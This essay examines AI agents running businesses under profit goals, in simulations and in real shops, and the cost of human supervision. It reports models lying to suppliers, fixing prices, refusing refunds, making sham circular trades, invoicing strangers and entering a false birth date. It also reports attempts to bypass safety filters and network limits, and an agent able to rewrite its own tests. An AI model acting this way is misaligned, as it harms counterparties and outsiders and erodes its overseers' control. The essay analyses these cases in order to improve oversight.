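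The rankings do not show whether honesty or misconduct earns more. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while dealing honestly with suppliers and customers, and GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, earned more alone than any model in the table. But GPT-6 Sol lied and won three of its four games. The OpenAI models may be better at running a shop, and the honest ones might have earned more with a few lies. To measure how lying affects profit, Andon would have to run the same model many times in the same market, allowing lies in some runs and banning them in others.

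### A revenue target and a failing business

A different goal can produce a different kind of cheating. CoffeeBench is a simulation in which six firms do business with each other for 90 days. Models made sham trades in a circle when their target was revenue.

Suppose firm A sells a load of coffee to firm B for $1,000, B sells it to C for $1,000, and C sells it back to A for $1,000. Each firm has recorded $1,000 in sales and spent $1,000, and A has its coffee back. The firms can repeat these trades as often as they like, recording more sales each time.

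If an owner switched the target from revenue to profit, the same circular trades would be pointless, because each firm's profit from them is zero. Vending-Bench avoids this trick by scoring the money in the bank. Under a profit target, though, the models would still have reasons to fix prices and squeeze suppliers. The models did not need to invent circular trades, because real companies have used them to impress investors.

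Losses can also change what an agent is willing to do. In *Claude Coke* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues at ETH Zurich put agents in charge of small businesses in a simulated supply chain, where coordination failures often led to bankruptcy. They then examined which tools a distressed agent would use to recover its losses. The pressure changed which tools the agents chose and how often they used them, and the choices were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. In a third set of experiments, they tested whether browser-using agents would complete illicit transactions when the web page hid their purpose.

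The researchers supplied the harmful tools, so their results show what agents do when a crime is easy to commit, not how readily they would seek one out. The financial pressure is realistic, however, since Luna's shop and Mona's café have both lost money for months. Neither agent is known to have committed a crime.

### "Whatever it takes"

One defence of the models is that they did as they were told. An employee who is told to "do whatever it takes" and that only the bank balance counts might reasonably think the employer does not want to hear about scruples. Anthropic gave the model running its office shop a milder instruction, to generate profits, and that model was too generous.

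But the instruction cannot explain why models differ so much under it. GPT-5.5 played the same game as Opus 4.7 and paid every refund. Opus 5.5 turned down cartels that Opus 5 would have joined. Even Fable 5 did not take "whatever it takes" literally, since it refused to commit insurance fraud.

There is some evidence that better-worded instructions reduce harmful behaviour. In an experiment on pricing agents, adding an instruction to avoid collusion removed the extra profit the agents had been making. TechRepublic cites a similar result from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI managers treat other AI agents. A clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

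Telling the model not to collude also costs the owner money. In the bottle example, a machine that gives up a stable cartel and cuts its price to $1.51 to compete loses $19.20 a day. An owner who looks only at profit would think the ban made the prompt worse, and might remove it.

A list of bans also covers only what its author thought of. TechRepublic recommends four: no false claims to business partners, no price coordination with competitors, no retaliation against complaints, and no refusal of valid refunds. These would have ruled out most of what Opus 5 did, but they would not clearly have stopped GPT-6 Sol from keeping goods that a supplier forgot to charge for, since it could do that without making any claim. TechRepublic also recommends that a person approve actions that affect outsiders, such as refusing a refund, when the risk or value exceeds a set level.

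### If the model knows it is a game

Models often noticed that the Arena was a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and nobody was harmed when it did. People who would never cheat a shopkeeper will lie in a board game, so Andon may have measured how models play games rather than how they would run a real business.

The simulation can't settle this serious objection. Andon could compare runs in which the model mentions the simulation with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognize the simulation without mentioning it. Behavior outside the simulation is better evidence. Luna hid from real job applicants that it was an AI, so at least one Claude model has withheld information for the sake of the business when people could be affected. But withholding an awkward fact is different from forging a price list,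 and Luna has not been found taking part in a cartel.

The objection also assumes that a model can tell a game from a real business. Models can be wrong about their situation, as when Claudius acted for a day and a half as if it had a body. A model that cheats only simulated customers could still cheat real ones if it mistook a real shop for a test. Real shops run by Andon's software look a lot like Andon's tests, because the agent receives the same kind of emails, stock lists and sales figures, in the same form.

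### What a human trader would do

Human buyers also exaggerate to get a lower price, and someone shopping for a sofa may well make up a cheaper one at another shop. Andon accepts that pushing hard for a low price is ordinary negotiation. No human has played the Arena under the same prompt, so it is quite possible that ambitious business students would lie more than Opus 5 did.

This excuses the bluffing better than it excuses the cartels. In the United States, people go to prison for fixing prices, and most shopkeepers never try it. A human buyer who invents quotes also has to deal with the same suppliers for years, and other suppliers hear about it. A company that sells an AI manager to a thousand shops would give them all the same habits at once, and a supplier who caught one manager lying might not learn that the other 999 do it too.

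The small number of games is a better reason for caution. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap as wide as 9 against 4 in 12 runs each would still appear by chance about one time in ten, so Fable 5 was probably the worse of the two. The contrast between Opus 5, which formed cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5, which formed none in four, is much stronger and would appear by chance only about once in 210 tries. But the two models faced different rivals, and a model cannot form a cartel if no rival wants one. The improvement is convincing because of the thirty recorded refusals.

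### Anthropic's audit and Andon's games

Anthropic judged Opus 5 much more favourably. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 24 July, calls Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of its behaviour. According to TechFeed, Anthropic also said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The account of Opus 5's conduct in the Arena appeared within a week.

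Anthropic did report a problem with honesty, finding a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. The model also made up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. These errors come from not knowing the right answer, which makes them different from the fault in the Arena, where a model that invents a supplier's quote has the real price in front of it.

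The two verdicts can both be right, because they may concern different victims. A model could be honest with its owner and still cheat those the owner trades with. One part of Anthropic's audit deals with misleading users, who give the model its instructions. In the Arena, the model lied to suppliers and competitors on behalf of the business it was working for.

Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company fits this explanation. It found occasional attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim. Forming cartels was also a way for Opus 5 to finish its task.

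These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. That is very rare for an assistant that answers single questions, but an agent running a vending machine for a year may need up to 6,000 messages. At that length, a fault with a 0.01% chance of occurring in each message would appear in almost half of the years. A profit goal also gives the agent the same incentive to misbehave every day, so it may be much more likely to misbehave on a given day than in an average conversation.

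Anthropic and Andon agree more closely about Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the model did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios. Andon also found that it had stopped fixing prices. Two days after the release, Andon published the price list that Opus 5.5 had made by multiplying by 0.79. An owner who cares how an AI manager treats wholesalers would have to test that directly, by having it deal with a wholesaler with money at stake.

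## How much of the profit goal have people really handed over?

An owner who fears that an AI manager will invent price quotes can limit what it may decide without asking. The companies that have tried AI managers have set very different limits.

| | VITAL | Tang Yu | Project Vend | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | The fund's partners | NetDragon | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
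| Who supplied the money | The fund | NetDragon | The organisers | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| What the AI decided | Whether its analysis supported an investment | Approval forms, reminders and staff evaluations, with unknown discretion | Stock, prices, reorders, replies to customers | Type of shop, stock, prices, hiring, rotas | Suppliers, menu prices, hiring, permit applications |
| Who approved payments | The partners | Human executives, presumably | A person, for most purchases | Luna for routine purchases, people for some others | Mona for routine orders |
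| Who employed the staff | The fund | NetDragon | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, presumably |
| Who rescued it from mistakes | The partners, who discussed its analysis | Unknown | Customers and the organisers' staff | Shop staff and Andon Labs | The baristas |
| Who could end it | The partners | NetDragon | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

The later systems made far more of the daily decisions, but people kept the capital and the power to stop in every case.

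### What Andon Labs kept

Leib wrote that Luna had taken "complete control" of the shop in San Francisco, leaving the founders free to sit back and watch. Luna's own list of its powers in *On Running a Real Business* includes the bank account, procurement, sales data, the website, hiring and scheduling. Luna also wrote that Andon had given it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences".

Most of those consequences fall on Andon Labs. The founders signed the lease, so the landlord would pursue their company for unpaid rent. Andon is also the staff's legal employer, so it owes their wages even if Luna empties its account, and only Andon can end their contracts.

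A company's board normally sets the target, finds the capital and replaces a chief executive who fails. People at Andon Labs do all of this for Luna. They also question its judgement, as a good board would. The staff member who asked Luna to reread its handbook didn't overrule it, but the request changed what it did.

Andon's own goal also differs from the one it gave its agents. It told Luna and Mona to make a profit, but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the company bills the café as a "controlled experiment", and AI Directory reports that it describes the shop the same way. An owner who needed the money would probably have cut the rent, changed the stock or replaced the manager after a few months of losses. Andon can keep a manager that loses money because it learns from the losses. It has delegated the pursuit of profit but still decides how much profit matters.

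Luna and Mona did get the job of interpreting the goal. Andon wrote a sentence about profit, and Luna responded by creating a gift shop. In the vending simulation, Opus 5 started selling wholesale to its rivals, although nobody had suggested it. The less an owner writes, the more the model has to interpret, even though the owner formally chose the goal.

### Pion

Andon Labs runs its real businesses on a platform called Pion, which it opened to outsiders as a research preview in September 2026. An owner can hand an existing business, or an idea for a new one, to an agent that keeps working between instructions. The agent has email, a phone, banking, a browser and a secure computer, according to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*.

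Humans contributed even less in Andon's December test on Pion, where the models came up with the business ideas themselves. Faisal reports that each business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments and web hosting, and that the agents could start other agents to help them.

Andon says it wants to find out when AI systems will be able to acquire resources in the real world by themselves, and that it needs more kinds of business than it could run alone. technews reports that the company accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, so it wants to build strong automated monitoring first.

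The monitoring would have to be automated because using people would cost too much. If a thousand businesses each needed 20 minutes of human attention a day, that would take about 333 hours a day, or the full working day of 42 people. Software can watch them all for much less. But if the monitor is itself a language model, it may accept the same false claims as the agent it watches, as Seymour Cash did with Claudius.

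### An AI chief executive with a $30 limit

The most ambitious attempt outside Andon Labs comes from Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, two of whose founders sold an earlier AI company to Microsoft. In July, Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Skyfall planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, let its AI run much of it, and try to double the revenue in six months.

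By November, Skyfall AI had bought three businesses. The system that runs them is called Steve, and the company's press release describes it as "the world's first AI CEO". Steve is a team of specialist agents with a program that simulates the business. For example, it can estimate how many buyers each advertising campaign would bring before it buys the ads. Afterwards, it can compare the forecast with what happened and correct the program.

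A separate policy engine checks each action against rules based on the type of decision, the cost and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall's example, Steve could issue refunds of up to $30 by itself but would have to ask about larger ones.

This is a sensible way to divide authority, but a limit on each action does little to control the total of many small ones. Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds in a shop where a drink cost $3 or $4, and nearly all of those refunds would have passed a $30 check. A limit on the daily total would catch them. Some of Steve's rules are also "learnt over time", and Steve can rewrite its own code and tests. Skyfall says such changes must stay within the owner's limits, but that safeguard depends largely on whether Steve can alter the rules that define those limits.

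Steve has already used this ability to address a problem between two agents. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing the same job back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access it needed. Steve changed its procedures so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports mixed results. Monthly revenue at one business rose by 127.7%. At another it was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to judge. According to Skyfall's press release, revenue at one business, probably the one that is 3% down, had stabilised after five years of decline.

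These are the company's own figures, and they measure revenue. An owner can double revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in, so the figures don't show whether Steve makes a profit. Skyfall measured the large rise over a quarter, but Steve had been running the business for only "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. A neglected product also often improves when any new owner pays attention to it. Skyfall could separate Steve's contribution by buying two similar businesses and giving one to Steve and the other to a human manager with the same budget.

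The press release is also inconsistent about how much Skyfall has handed over. In it, Skyfall offers $2 million to buy five more start-ups and run them "completely autonomously", but also says that a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. If a human owner does this, Steve has less authority than Luna had when it chose what kind of shop to open.

### Agents with a bank account and few rules

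Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents on real businesses, set fewer limits. Its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the model took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and was told to grow the business as much as possible. The agent made some legitimate improvements to the code, but bot detectors kept it off the sites where it wanted to advertise. It then paid $99.50 for 50 testers to raise the number of users, and gave them an incentive to buy the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free.

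The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck put the loss at $447. Only $99.50 of that came from the agent's funds, so most of the rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They earned nothing from customers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked computer code and emailed people who had published code online. When email providers blocked it, it sent 50 strangers invoices for work they had never ordered, using the payment company Stripe, which delivers invoices by email. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the model treated this as "a legitimate workaround for delivery". The invoices, including a few from Grok 4.5, totaled $12,431.

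People at Bottleneck stopped both agents and voided the invoices after recipients complained. They were still able to intervene, but it took outsiders to notice the problem. By the end, the seven agents had sent 2,797 emails. Most chose to sleep for much of the three days, one of them for more than 40 hours at a stretch, so an owner who checked in at random would often have seen nothing wrong.

Andon's December test used a similar goal but added rules. Agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours. Faisal reports no flood of unwanted email, and all 12 sales came through Google advertisements. The tests used different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rules were the reason, but the one-line ban on cold emails is the obvious explanation.

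The test was also supposed to run without human help, but the agents kept running into forms meant for people. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for help 21 times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other two models tried to pass to a person, but it twice entered a made-up date of birth. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do that because it would be a false statement about identity. Neon would look the most capable of the three if judged only by the number of human interventions, even though it was the one that gave false information on the forms.

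### The case for keeping the goal

One response is for people to keep the profit goal and give agents only bounded tasks. The owner of the Stockholm café would decide what to sell and whether to stay open in winter. Mona would order bread before each supplier's deadline, up to a fixed sum, and apply for any permits the owner wanted.

The real businesses partly support this proposal. Mona handled permit applications well, and a fixed procedure for quoting prices probably helped Claudius more than an AI boss with a profit target did. Even then, Anthropic found that its agents needed "a great deal of human support", partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

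Human approval also caught errors, though fewer than an owner might hope. Anthropic made Claudius check with a person before buying anything, but that rule covers only payments. It would not by itself have stopped the onion contract or the offer of a job below the minimum wage, because both were promises that required no immediate payment. An approval rule therefore needs to cover contracts, job offers and unusual discounts as well as payments.

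The law also gives people a good reason to want the final decision. An AI cannot be a legal director in places such as Delaware, and it cannot employ anyone, so a person or a company is responsible for what it does and would have to pay any fine.

A practical objection is that somebody still has to write the list of bounded tasks, notice when the list is wrong and think of the next product, which is most of a manager's job. An owner who keeps all of that work gets useful clerical help from the AI but still has to pay a manager or do the job unpaid.

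### What supervision costs

Suppose an AI-run shop earns $60 a day before the cost of supervision, and a human manager costs $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table compares the shop with a business that earns a hundred times as much.

| Supervision per day | Cost | Left from $60 | Left from $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $7.50 | $52.50 | $5,992.50 |
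| 1 hour | $30 | $30 | $5,970 |
| 2 hours | $60 | $0 | $5,940 |
| 8 hours | $240 | −$180 | $5,760 |

Two hours of supervision use up the small shop's whole profit. The larger business can employ a full-time supervisor for 4% of its profit.

However, size helps only if the decisions get bigger rather than more numerous. If the shop's agent makes 40 decisions a day and each takes three minutes to check, that accounts for the two hours. A large business that places 40 orders of a hundred times the value still pays $60 for checking. But a chain of a hundred small shops has 4,000 decisions to check, which takes 200 hours and costs $6,000, so the profit is gone again. The same calculation applies to a company that puts one AI manager into many small shops.

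The owner can save most of this cost by having the manager check only the larger decisions. If 36 of the 40 are small enough to go through automatically, as with Steve's refunds, the manager checks the other four in 12 minutes, for $6.

Even those 12 minutes are worth paying for only if the agent goes wrong often enough. Suppose it makes a $100 mistake every five days, and the manager catches half of them. The checks then save $10 a day and cost $6. If a better model makes the same mistake every ten days, the checks save only $5 a day, and the owner would be $1 a day better off without the manager, even though the unchecked mistakes would cost $10 a day.

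Rare disasters change this calculation. A $20,000 mistake with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each day costs an average of $20 a day, more than all the small mistakes together. Yet an owner has about a 91% chance of seeing none in the first 90 days, so one who judges by experience could easily dismiss the supervisor too early.

These calculations also leave out everyone except the owner. When Qwen sent invoices to 50 strangers, the strangers bore the lost time and worry. The owner gains nothing from supervision that protects outsiders unless harming them would bring legal penalties or public anger. This is the best argument for requiring some supervision even where the owner would rationally drop it.

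### Will competition remove the supervisor?

The argument that people will hand over more of the profit goal starts from the cost of supervision. A shop that pays no supervisor can charge less than an otherwise identical shop that does. Anthropic wrote after its first month with Claudius that an AI doesn't have to be perfect for businesses to adopt it, and in some cases only has to match human performance at a lower cost.

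Supervision is also slow. An agent can negotiate with a supplier at three in the morning, but if its manager doesn't approve the order until nine, the offer may have expired. Managers will probably first stop reviewing the kinds of decisions they nearly always approve. As models improve, more decisions fall into that group, until the human chooses only the goal and perhaps reads a monthly summary.

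Andon Labs expects this and is building for it. In its profile on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*), the company promises organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". In a job advertisement on the same site, it predicts that by 2027 AI models will be useful without the software that companies now build around them, and that the only software still needed will be safety protocols to align and control the models.

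Automation bias is some reason to call human supervision a "mirage", and someone presumably approved the purchase of a PlayStation in the newsroom trial. But people stopped Qwen's invoices and reminded Luna of its own handbook. Their supervision came late and missed things, but both episodes would have lasted longer without it.

The forecast about software fits Andon's record poorly, since Claudius got better at running its shop partly because it had better tools. Newer models may need such tools less, but every business in the December test lost money even with a full set of them. Andon also sells a platform for businesses without human supervisors, so it gains if customers believe the forecast.

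In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to expect slower change. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. On this account, even once a model is good enough to run a shop, banks, landlords, insurers and courts still have to decide how to deal with a business that no person runs.

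The agents' trouble with ordinary websites fits this well. Bot detectors blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from advertising its app, and sign-up forms asked the December agents for a date of birth. Neither obstacle has much to do with business skill, and some barriers like these are already disappearing. Bottleneck's agents had real bank accounts, and at least one company sells a payment card made for agents.

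Skyfall's approach could also avoid obstacles that slow AI adoption at established companies, where managers may resist giving up their authority and staff have to be retrained or dismissed. Skyfall looks for businesses run by their owners or a handful of people, and Stanciuc cites a report that any workers would receive a "generous departure package". If such firms earn more than their rivals, unsupervised AI management could spread without any large company deciding to adopt it.

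That would require an AI-run business to make more money than a similar one run by a human. Luna and Mona are losing money, and Skyfall has reported revenue but no profit. The office vending machine is the best candidate, since Petersson doubts that people could do much better with it. But an owner also risks least by handing over the profit goal for a vending machine, because its limited slots and captive customers already restrict what the agent can do.
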